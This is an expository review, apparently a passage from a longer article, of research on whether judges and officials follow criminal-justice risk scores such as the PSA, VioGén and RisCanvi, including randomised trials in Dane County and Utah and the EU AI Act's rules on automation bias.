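# Do judges and prosecutors follow risk scores? Evidence from pre-trial detention, protection orders and prison leave

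## The scores and the people who decide with them

Courts, police forces and prisons in many countries use risk assessment tools, which are fixed procedures that turn facts about a person or a case into an estimate of the chance of a future event, such as a new offence or a missed court date. The tool's output is a score, either a number or a level such as low, medium or high. Some tools or their guidelines also attach a recommendation to the score, such as release without conditions. The law leaves the decision to a person, usually a judge. Researchers have studied whether that person really decides or mostly ratifies the score, using experiments, court records, surveys, interviews, courtroom observation and the text of judgments.

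Pre-trial detention, protection orders and prison leave are useful to study because each requires an official to guess what someone will do next. Most of the statistical evidence comes from the United States, but much of what researchers know about protection orders and prison leave comes from Spain.

### Three decisions

Pre-trial detention means holding an accused person in custody before trial. In the United States a judge rules on it within days of the arrest. According to Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), a study of judges in four large criminal courts, the judge can keep the person in jail, release them with conditions such as cash bail, a curfew or electronic monitoring, or release them without conditions. The legal test varies by state. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows detention only where no set of conditions would reasonably assure that the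 accused returns to court and that other people stay safe. So the judge has to predict whether a person the law presumes innocent will flee or endanger others. Court staff told Esthappan that hearings last from 30 seconds to fifteen minutes, most often five. Nearly five million people a year go through these hearings.

A protection order, or restraining order, restricts a suspected abuser to protect a victim. In Spain, an investigating judge issues it under Article 544 ter of the Criminal Procedure Act. The judge needs well-founded indications that the suspect committed a violent or similar offence against a partner or relative, and an objective situation of risk that calls for protection. A hearing must take place within 72 hours of the application. The order can bar the suspect from the home and from any contact with the victim, and can temporarily settle who stays in the home and who looks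 after the children. A risk score helps assess the danger to the victim but not the evidence of an offence, so a judge can refuse an order for lack of evidence whatever the score.

Prison leave lets a prisoner spend a short period outside during the sentence. Spain's prison law of 1979 allows ordinary leave of up to seven days at a time to prisoners outside the strictest security grade who have served a quarter of the sentence and do not show bad conduct. A panel of prison staff, the Junta de Tratamiento (prison board), considers the request. A prison supervision judge, the juez de vigilancia penitenciaria, approves the longer leaves of prisoners in the ordinary grade and hears the prisoner's complaint if the board refuses. Under the Prison Regulations of 1996, staff must report against leave when the prisoner's record, personality or circumstances make it likely that he or she will abscond,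 reoffend or come back worse prepared for release. The board works from a file that staff have built up over months or years, and its members may know the prisoner personally. A score would probably count for more with an American bail judge, who knows little else about the defendant, though this is an untested guess.

### From the form to the judge

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is among the best-known tools in American bail hearings. A private foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, developed it. A pre-trial officer looks up nine facts in court and police records, including the person's age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear. Each fact earns points, which are converted into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The points also determine whether the person gets a warning flag for a new violent arrest. Local officials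 design a grid that matches each pair of scores to a recommendation, such as release without conditions or release with regular check-ins.

The judge gets a score and a proposed decision together. In the hearings Esthappan describes, the officer presents the score, the prosecutor and the public defender summarise the evidence and ask for an outcome, and the judge then talks through the case and rules. The officer formally has no say in the result, but filling in the form leaves some room for judgment. Esthappan cites earlier research in which court staff adjusted their entries until the output matched their own view of the defendant.

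Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police decide how closely to protect a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) describes the procedure. At the police station, an officer goes through an online form with the woman, as part of a process that takes at least a couple of hours. The officer marks each risk factor, such as weapons in earlier assaults, jealousy, pregnancy or economic dependence, as present or absent, and can also draw on police databases and witnesses. One published version of the form has 39 items. A formula, which the psychologist in charge declined to disclose, turns the answers into a risk level. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Each level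 brings its own police measures, from discreet checks on the woman at the lowest to an alarm button or a guard on her house at the highest. The ministry has revised the form several times, and the Basque police use their own scale.

Officers then send the forms and the risk level to the prosecutor and the judge, in a file that may also hold the woman's statement, medical reports and the suspect's record. The package of measures sets out what police should do and contains no recommendation on whether the judge should grant or refuse an order.

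A tool that suits the police may suit a court less well. For *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), Martínez Garay coordinated a University of Valencia team of lawyers and statisticians that examined VioGén and two other Spanish systems. VioGén is designed to miss few women in real danger, even if that means many false alarms. The team argues that these false alarms do little harm when they only lead to extra police attention for the woman, because such measures barely affect the man's rights. It considers it much more questionable for a court to order him out of his home automatically on the basis of the same risk level.

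RisCanvi is the risk assessment tool of the prison service of Catalonia, a Spanish region that runs its own prisons. Psychologists, social workers and other prison professionals fill it in from interviews and the prisoner's file, and repeat the assessment during the sentence. It has a short screening version and a complete one, and estimates five kinds of risk, including violent reoffending. Staff may choose a different risk level from the one the formula proposes. The result goes to the prison board, and can reach the prosecutor and the supervision judge when the board's decision comes up for approval or review.

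RisCanvi levels are not tied to fixed actions. Martínez Garay's team believes that the tool's managers see low risk as a reason for freer conditions but do not see high risk as an automatic reason for harsher ones. The team thinks this is sensible and asks for clear written guidance saying so, for the courts as well. Without fixed actions, agreement between scores and decisions is harder to measure than with the PSA, where a researcher can check whether the judge did what the grid proposed. A researcher studying RisCanvi first has to decide which levels count as a favourable recommendation.

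### Weighted checklists

None of these three tools much resembles what people now usually mean by artificial intelligence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on AI and judicial decisions and concluded that most risk tools in use rest on classical statistics. They found only one working tool in this field that uses advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Some developers choose the risk factors and their weights from theory and earlier research. Others run a regression on records of past cases to calculate how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome. The PSA's nine weights appear to come from a logistic regression, the standard kind for yes-or-no outcomes, rounded to whole numbers so that an officer can add them up. VioGén's formula is, in the words of the psychologist in charge, a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight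 to the items most closely associated with repeat violence.

Researchers usually grade risk-scoring tools by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend (or miss court) had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 means the tool does no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks everyone correctly.

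Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values of 0.64 to 0.73 from a systematic review of six pre-trial tools, including the PSA. Another review, of sentencing tools, found values of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people and a wider range in smaller studies. Catanzaro reports values of 0.658 to 0.8 for VioGén, from a 2017 study by the team behind it.

A tool in this range ranks people better than chance but still misclassifies many individuals, especially when the event is rare. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 will reoffend, and that a tool labels 65% of them high risk along with 35% of everyone else, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.7 allows. The high-risk group then contains 65 people who will reoffend and 315 who will not, so about five in six high-risk labels are false alarms. Of the 620 people labelled low risk, only 35 will reoffend. Moving the cut-off changes the balance between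 missed cases and false alarms, and choosing it is a policy decision that statistics alone cannot settle.

Martínez Garay's team found the same pattern in both Spanish tools. Few people with a low risk level reoffend, but many with a high level do not either. With VioGén, part of the gap between predicted and actual assaults probably exists because police protection prevents some of them. Either way, a judge who releases someone with a high score is not necessarily ignoring good evidence.

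### Overrides, deference and automation bias

The common legal position is that officials may use a risk score but must make the decision themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that judges may consider a risk score at sentencing but may not treat it as determinative. Under the European Union's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement, a decision that seriously affects a person may rest solely on automated processing only if a member state authorises it with safeguards, including a right to human intervention. An official signs every decision that follows a VioGén or RisCanvi level, so no decision is formally left to either tool alone.

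A signature is weak evidence of who made a decision, and research on that question needs fixed terms. Writers use "override" for two kinds of departure. A judge who detains someone when the PSA grid proposed release overrides the recommendation. A police officer who raises a VioGén level overrides the score itself, and everyone who handles the case afterward sees the changed level. Deference means following the score because it is the score, with little independent judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A judge can defer knowingly, for instance to avoid blame if a release goes wrong, whereas a judge with automation bias may sincerely believe that he or she weighed everything. A judge who reads the whole file, forms a view and finds that the score matches it shows neither, but can issue the same ruling as the other two.

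### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in policing, prisons and courts. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people who oversee them to understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on their output automatically or too much, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. The article requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that officials resist wrong scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does too little about design and context as causes of the bias.

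Martínez Garay's team thinks Article 14 does not cover VioGén or RisCanvi, because it reads the Act's definition of an AI system as requiring a capacity to adapt after deployment and finds that neither tool has one. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which says a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also treat adaptiveness as optional.

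The team could still be right, because in the same guidelines the Commission also excludes certain systems built on linear or logistic regression and any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. A weighted checklist might fall under one of these exclusions. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, however, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that logistic regression falls within the Act when officials use it to make decisions about people. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

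If the tools do count as AI, they are almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include systems that police use to rate the danger to victims of domestic violence, systems that judges consult when issuing restraining orders, and systems that prisons use to predict reoffending. A system stays high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status. The Commission had not adopted a final version of the guidelines by 20 November 2026.

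For now the argument has no practical effect on either tool. In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the Act's high-risk duties for uses of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act will cover systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. A redesign could bring that date forward. The Valencia team reports steps towards one in both cases, with work to add some AI to VioGén and proposals for similar changes to RisCanvi after an outside audit.

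## Why agreement with a score does not prove influence

The simplest way to check whether judges follow a risk score is to count how often their decisions match it. That share is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = P(decision = recommendation)

Anyone with records of both the recommendation and the ruling can calculate the proportion of cases in which the two agree, but that proportion does not show what difference the score made.

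That difference is the score's influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use a compact notation for it. D(1) is the decision a judge would make in a case after seeing the recommendation, and D(0) is the decision the same judge would make in that case without it. The recommendation influenced the case if the two differ. Over many cases, the net shift towards the recommendation, R, is:

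net shift = P(D(1) = R) − P(D(0) = R)

The first term is the ordinary agreement rate. The second is how often judges' decisions match a recommendation they never saw, which cannot be calculated from the records of a court where every judge sees the score.

### A thousand cases

Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases, and a tool recommends release or detention in each. When the judges cannot see the recommendation, 800 of their decisions match it. When they can see it in the same cases, 850 match. Showing the recommendation therefore produces a net increase of 50 matching decisions, or five percentage points, but someone who knew only about the 850 matches would report that judges follow the tool 85% of the time.

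More than 50 decisions may have changed. Some judges may distrust the tool and move away from it, which would cancel part of the movement towards it. Both columns below fit the figures of 800 and 850.

| Cases in which the decision... | 50 towards, none away | 70 towards, 20 away |
|---|---|---|
| matches with or without the score | 800 | 780 |
| matches only when the judge sees the score | 50 | 70 |
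| matches only when the judge does not see it | 0 | 20 |
| never matches | 150 | 130 |
| **Decisions that changed** | **50** | **90** |

The true number could be far higher. At most 200 decisions could have moved towards the score, because only 200 differed from it at first. If all 200 did, 150 others must have moved away from it. The two agreement rates are therefore compatible with anything from 50 to 350 changed decisions. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a statistics paper about product tests and other interventions, derives general limits of this kind, using whatever researchers know about each individual beforehand. It also warns that a change with no average effect can still hurt a sizeable group. In a bail court, 50 extra detentions and 50 extra releases would leave the detention rate unchanged.

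Nobody observes D(1) and D(0) for the same case, because a judge rules on it once. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking people to decide twice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 online participants diagnosed fictitious patients, saw a tool's advice and then answered again. Where the first answer already matched the advice, the researchers drew no conclusion about reliance, because they could not tell it from independent agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on AI advice and similarly concluded that agreement with the advice does not show how it affected people or whether they were right to accept it.

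### The same facts behind the score and the ruling

Judges can match a hidden score partly by coincidence. If a tool recommends release in 90% of cases, and a judge releases 90% of defendants for reasons that have nothing to do with the tool or its inputs, they will agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

A score and a judge's decision can also agree because both are based on the same facts. In Spain, the VioGén form and the woman's statement in the judge's file can come from the same visit to the police station. If she describes a knife, the officer ticks the item for weapons and the judge reads about the knife. A recommendation and a judge's decision can also agree because both follow the same law. The New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out how staff turn PSA scores into a recommendation. Its second step is to check for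 charges, such as murder, for which state law presumes detention. The judge has to apply the same presumption.

Judges often agree with risk scores they have not seen. In a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), higher scores went with harsher rulings even when the judge never saw them. Ben-Michael and colleagues put judges' agreement with the recommendation at 69.9% when they were not shown it and 75.5% when they were.

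Wrong scores help to show whether people follow a score or reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, because the score and the evidence then support different conclusions. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged legal cases from testimony, some before and some after seeing an AI assessment. When the assessment was wrong, the judgments of those who had already seen it were further from what the testimony supported, so it had influenced them. When the assessment was right, seeing it first made no statistically significant difference in the larger of the paper's two experiments.

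Sometimes a score matches an official's decision because the official influenced the score, as when court staff adjust their entries until the output fits their own view. Spanish police officers rarely change the risk level that VioGén assigns automatically, but they fill in the form it is based on, so the level already reflects much of their own assessment.

### Low agreement, strong influence

A low agreement rate does not prove independence either. Suppose a tool gives 30 of 1,000 defendants its top score and recommends detaining them. Judges detain 10 of the 30 when they cannot see the score and 28 when they can. In the other 970 cases, judges ignore the tool and match its recommendation 582 times whether or not they see the score. Overall agreement rises only from 59% to 61%, even though seeing the score leads judges to detain 18 more of the 30 top-scored defendants.

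Judges agree with the score in 59.2% of cases when they don't see it and 61% when they do. Seeing the score changes their decisions only for about 30 people with the top scores, 18 more of whom go to jail when the judge sees it. A researcher who saw only the 61% would probably conclude that these judges decide independently. Because an average over all cases hides this effect, a study would have to examine the top scores separately to find it.

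### Influence through police and prosecutors

A score can also influence judges indirectly, by affecting what other people request. In *Directive 2016-6 v2.0*, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office told police to presume that they should apply for a complaint-warrant, rather than issue a summons, when either of the PSA's two main scores was 3 or higher. The office lowered the threshold from 4 to 3 to match the courts' grid, which recommended monitoring from a score of 3.

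In New Jersey, a person charged on a warrant goes to the county jail for up to 48 hours, and only then can a prosecutor seek detention until trial. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, a PSA flag for new violent crime also created a presumption that the prosecutor would ask for detention. A judge who never looked at the score but granted whatever prosecutors asked for would still be following it indirectly. Something similar could happen in Catalonia if a supervision judge skips the RisCanvi report but usually approves what the prison board proposes.

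Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, gave 18 judges in San Diego eight invented robbery cases each. They varied the defendant's record, his ties to the area, and the bail that the prosecutor and the defence lawyer asked for. Ties to the area affected bail most, then the prosecutor's request, then the record. Average bail rose from $1,916 when the prosecutor asked for about $1,600 to $2,918 when the prosecutor asked for about $6,250, roughly 22 cents for each extra dollar requested.

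Observers then sat in on 106 real cases before five of the same judges. The judges set bail almost entirely in line with the prosecutor's request. Ties to the area and criminal record, which had swayed the judges in the written cases, did not help explain the bail they set once the researchers accounted for the lawyers' requests. The severity of the crime affected bail mostly because the lawyers asked for more when the crime was worse.

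The courtroom result also shows only agreement, in this case between judges and prosecutors. Both heard the same facts, and a prosecutor who knows the judge may ask for what the judge is likely to grant. The experiment on paper avoids that problem because the researchers set the requests, but the judges knew that a student was studying them and may have wanted to look even-handed. The influence of prosecutors probably lies between the two results.

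The judges' files in Ebbesen and Konecni's study also held a bail recommendation from the probation department. A footnote explains that they left it out mainly because, in the few cases where anyone mentioned it in court, the prosecutor's request was identical. Prosecutors may have copied the department or reached the same figure on their own. If they copied it, some of the influence that the study attributes to prosecutors was the department's. The same uncertainty arises when a prosecutor's request matches a risk score.

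The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in New York City. *Release and Bail Decisions in New York City* (Phillips, 2004) drew on courtroom observation and court records for about 2,000 cases in Manhattan and Brooklyn, and concluded that prosecutors' requests dominated the rulings. The city's Criminal Justice Agency also sends the courts a recommendation on release. A follow-up brief, CJA (2005), reported that this recommendation affected whether judges released people without bail, but much less than the prosecutor's request did. Yet prosecutors read the recommendation before making their request, according to the news site City Limits. A statistical model that holds the prosecutor's request constant leaves out any influence the recommendation had through that request, so the recommendation's total influence could be larger than the model estimates.

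Mandeep Dhami found a similar habit among judges in two British courts. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), a simple rule predicted bail decisions better than a model in which judges weigh all the relevant facts. The judges relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, which Dhami called "passing the buck". In an earlier experiment by Dhami and Peter Ayton, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, a rule with only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants.

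A rule that predicts a judge's rulings well is not necessarily the rule the judge uses. Judges and police might agree because both respond to the same facts of the case. But Dhami also found that the earlier decisions had no significant relation to the characteristics of the case, which weakens that explanation, at least for facts on the record. A judge who relies on earlier decisions might treat a score as one more of them, or might ignore it because the prosecutor's request already settles the matter.

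### Four things a score can change

A score can change whether a defendant is detained, a protection order is issued or prison leave is granted. It can also change the conditions while the decision stays the same. A New Jersey defendant with a score of 3 might be released with or without the score, but monitored only because the grid recommends it. A researcher who counts only releases would miss this influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues left monitoring, drug testing and stay-away orders out of their analysis.

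The reasons a judge gives may not show whether the score influenced the decision. A judge may refuse leave on the usual grounds and add the score because it looks objective, or follow the score and cite only facts from the file. Sincere reasons can also be wrong. Ebbesen and Konecni (1985), in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, concluded from a range of evidence on bail, sentencing and plea bargaining that the policies decision-makers believe they follow differ from the ones that guide them.

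A score can also change who gets blamed. If a released person commits a serious crime, the judge can point to the low score, even if he or she would have released the person anyway. The prospect of blame can then affect the next ruling. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it, whatever he or she believes about the risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports evidence consistent with this from Kentucky, where judges became more lenient after the state attached lenient recommendations to risk levels that most judges were already using.

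*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behavior. Fear of blame could explain this pattern, but it might also lead judges to detain more of the defendants who look risky even without a score, so the rise in agreement does not show how much the recommendation contributed.

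Each study design can detect some of these changes and not others:

| Study design | Decision | Conditions | Reasons given | Who bears the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment that hides the score in some real cases | Yes, as a net shift | Yes, if researchers record them | Only if researchers compare the stated reasons | No |
| Court records before and after a tool arrives | Yes, if nothing else changed at the same time | Yes, if the records list them | Rarely | Only indirectly |
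| Survey of judges | Only as judges report it, or in invented cases | Same as for the decision | Yes, as judges report them | Yes, as judges see it |
| Interviews | Only as people describe it | Only as people describe them | Yes, including reasons left out of the ruling | Yes, as people see it |
| Courtroom observation | The ruling, but not the ruling without the score | Same as for the decision | Yes, those spoken aloud | Sometimes |
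| Reading of judgments | The ruling, but not the ruling without the score | Same as for the decision | Yes, those in writing | Rarely |

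## Experiments in which some decision-makers see the score

Researchers can measure a score's influence directly if a court lets them show it in a random selection of real cases and hide it in the rest. Random selection makes the two groups of cases similar, so a difference in decisions that is too large to be chance comes from the score. Courts seldom agree to this. Researchers tested bail guidelines in Philadelphia decades ago, but Imai and colleagues knew of no randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in a criminal court before their own, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

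### Odd and even case numbers

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county, which includes the state capital, Madison. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in sequence as they came in. Court staff printed the PSA report for the hearing in even-numbered cases, and their software blocked them from printing it in odd-numbered ones. The court clerk usually read the number aloud, so everyone in the room knew whether there should be a printout. No official could think of a way to rig the numbering.

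In both groups the judge read the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, heard a prosecutor and a public defender, and could look up state court records on a computer. In the even-numbered cases the judge also had the two scores, the flag for violence, the recommendation, and the facts about the person's record they were based on. Both lawyers got copies, usually minutes before the hearing. Each hearing took three to seven minutes.

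Commissioners, the judicial officers who handle first appearances, decided these cases. They chose between a signature bond, under which the arrestee promises to return and pays nothing up front, and cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to be released. Wisconsin has a procedure for holding someone without bail, but it was so burdensome that nobody used it, and a commissioner who wanted to keep a person in jail set a high cash bail. The trial therefore measures bail decisions, which only partly determine who is detained. Some people given cash bail pay it and are released, and some given a signature bond stay in jail because of an immigration hold or another case.

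### The same number of releases, but different people

The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first twelve months, 948 with the printout and 943 without. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 cases in each group. The numbers for small and large cash bail barely differed. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

That conclusion is right on average, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts for the same cases, sorted by PSA recommendation, show changes in both directions.

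| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, all cases | 75% (705 of 943) | 74% (705 of 948) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| **Decision matches the recommendation** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

With the printout, the judge was harsher towards people the PSA marked for bail and more lenient towards the others, and the two changes cancelled out. The printout raised the judge's agreement with the PSA by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the true increase plausibly lies between 2 and 10 points. On the central estimate, the printout changed at least one decision in eighteen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's own table gives that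 rate for cases where they did not see it.

Imai and colleagues also found evidence, which they call suggestive, that the effect differed by sex. By their counts, the share of women who got a signature bond was 79% without the printout and 84% with it, while for men it was 74% and 72%. Only about 400 of the arrestees were women.

The full thirty months of data confirm the shift. In the summary of their final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call it modest but statistically significant. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner had no printout and 45% when the commissioner had one. Most of the difference was a rise in bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%. The 13-point drop in signature bonds is considerably larger than the overall figure,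 as one would expect if a score matters most near the top of the scale, though the report may have picked a striking example.

In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues also found that bail decisions varied less in type and amount when the printout was present, an effect they call strong. A score can make a court more uniform without making it harsher or more lenient.

### Errors nobody can see

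Whether the printout led to better decisions is harder to establish. To count a judge's mistakes, a researcher has to know what each person would have done if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows this for people given cash bail, because they either stayed in jail or paid and were released under a different order. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every study that evaluates bail decisions.

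Ben-Michael and colleagues define two errors. A missed risk is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again. An unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Only missed risks appear in the records.

The random split gives a way round the gap. The two groups contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, apart from chance. Each of these people either got a signature bond and duly behaved, or got an unnecessary bail. If the first share is one point higher in one group, the second share must be one point lower there:

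change in unnecessary bail = −(change in successful releases)

The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper show how this works for new arrests. Without the printout, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and were not arrested again, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by 0.7 percentage points, although its starting level is unknown. Missed risks fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two errors together fell by 1.7 points.

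The margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way, so a drop of that size could be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the features of each case and also find no significant change in missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. A trial of this size could still have missed a modest improvement or harm.

The final report adds later outcomes. The rate of new arrests was 28% with the printout and 27% without, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in this county. The other is that bail itself may change little, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not under low cash bail. If so,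 even a judge who followed a perfect score exactly could hardly have changed these outcomes.

### A supervision level that nobody decided

The method for counting errors assumes that the PSA printout affects defendants only through the bail decision. One reason the interim report gives to doubt this is that the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when announcing the ruling in front of the arrestee, though that probably matters little.

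The other reason, which matters more, is how supervision was set. Commissioners could refer a released person to the county's pre-trial office for supervision, but they rarely if ever said how strict it should be. The office applied the level in the PSA recommendation in even-numbered cases, while its staff used their own judgment in odd-numbered ones. Two people on the same bond could therefore face different check-ins because of their case numbers.

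This is the trial's clearest case of a score determining a decision, and it happened outside the courtroom. The published analyses leave out supervision, so they do not report it.

### What the PSA would have done alone

The Dane County trial never let the tool decide cases, which critics of human judgment sometimes propose doing. But staff calculated a PSA recommendation for every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare the recommendations with the judge's decisions.

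When the judge and the PSA agree, neither does better, so the comparison depends on the cases where they disagree. Among the cases where the judge did not get the printout, there were 195 in which the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person on a signature bond, so the outcome of that release is known. In another 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, so the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. The researchers calculate the comparison under the best and worst assumptions about the missing outcomes, use the printout group to narrow the range, and report the full range that remains.

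Even the range shows fairly clearly that following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions, without a significant reduction in missed risks. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases in this group, while the judge, who had not seen the recommendation, imposed it in 25%. The pattern was strongest for non-white arrestees.

Whether the judge or the PSA is preferable depends on how bad one thinks each error is. For missed court dates, the judge is preferable if an unnecessary bail counts at least 1.63 times as heavily as a missed risk. For violent arrests, the threshold is about a third. Below those weights, the data don't show which is better, and the PSA was not preferable at any weight the researchers tried. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that is now well out of date. Its decisions, like the PSA's, included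 more unnecessary bail than the judge's.

The harshness may come from the county's grid rather than the scores, since a higher cut-off would have produced fewer recommendations for bail from the same nine facts. The commissioner who heard most of the cases suspected that the grid came out of a debate about community standards that people had too little time to prepare for.

### One commissioner

That commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the vast majority of the hearings, so the trial is good evidence about how one man used a score and much weaker evidence about judges in general. The standard error of 2.0 points accounts for chance in which cases got a printout, but not in who heard them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) studies this problem by replacing the real decisions in the Dane County data with those of simulated judges, to see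 how their biases would change the estimated effect.

Hanson told the researchers that he read the printout by starting with the score for missing court and any missed dates in the past two years, then checking whether the person had a case pending, then looking at the score for new crime. He said he paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, and less attention to the recommendation than to the scores, but his decisions still moved towards the recommendation.

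The judge may have been following the scores or using the facts listed beneath them. The staff who filled in the PSA searched more databases than he could, and prosecutors admitted that their own search was sometimes less thorough. A judge who changes a ruling because the printout lists two missed court dates is using better information rather than deferring to the score. The trial randomised the whole sheet, so it cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the facts. A third group in which the judge saw the facts but no score would have done so.

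The measured influence is probably too small, for two reasons. Hanson said that with experience he became better at guessing what the PSA would have shown in the odd-numbered cases. Also, a person who was arrested again could be assigned to the other group, and a commissioner might remember the earlier printout. The published analyses deal with repeat arrests by counting only first arrests, but nothing removes the effect of Hanson's guessing.

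Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed that it improved his decisions. When asked in December 2019, he said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail. The final report found no effect on any of them. The county had stopped hiding the score four years before those results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that staff would print it for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020.

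### Utah, where judges decide on paper

The same research group set up further trials. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes one that began in Polk County, Iowa, in January 2018. A larger one took place in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from it.

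Utah judges made the first decision on bail without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. They logged into an online system and read the charges and the arresting officer's statement, which was a paragraph or two long. They could also search for a criminal record. Roughly half of the defendants were assigned to have the PSA added to the file, and they kept that assignment for any later arrest.

These judges were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. Without the PSA, they released 18% of defendants without cash bail, although the tool recommended this for about two-thirds. With the PSA, they released 24% this way. Agreement with the recommendation rose from about 42% to 48%, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce in a sample of this size. Even when judges saw a recommendation to release without cash bail, they demanded bail in 72% of cases, compared with 80% when they did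 not see the recommendation.

Agreement rose by about as much as in Dane County, but here almost all of the change was towards leniency. That makes sense if a score draws judges partway towards it from wherever they start. If so, a finding such as "the PSA makes judges more lenient" depends as much on the judges and the local grid as on the PSA. The comparison gives no support to the idea that a score has a bigger effect on judges who have only a few lines of text to go on, but the two courts differ in too many ways to settle the question.

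Utah judges seemed to have information that the recommendation left out. When judges had not seen the PSA and it would have recommended release, police rearrested 14.0% of people given cash bail and 9.8% of those who were not. The judges may have picked out the riskier people, or cash bail may itself have made rearrest more likely, for instance by causing someone to lose a job. The raw figures are consistent with both explanations.

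The Utah paper also changes what counts as a good decision. In the Dane County analysis, cash bail counts as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if bail would have prevented nothing. The newer method distinguishes people who would be arrested again only if they did not get cash bail, people who would be arrested again only if they did, people who would be arrested either way, and people who would not be arrested in either case. This requires the stronger assumption that, because the researchers have the papers the judges read, they can match similar cases that judges decided differently and treat the difference in outcome as the effect of the decision.

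### Predictions on a screen

Before results from the Dane County trial came out, other researchers had run laboratory experiments on the same question. In most of them, lay people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate.

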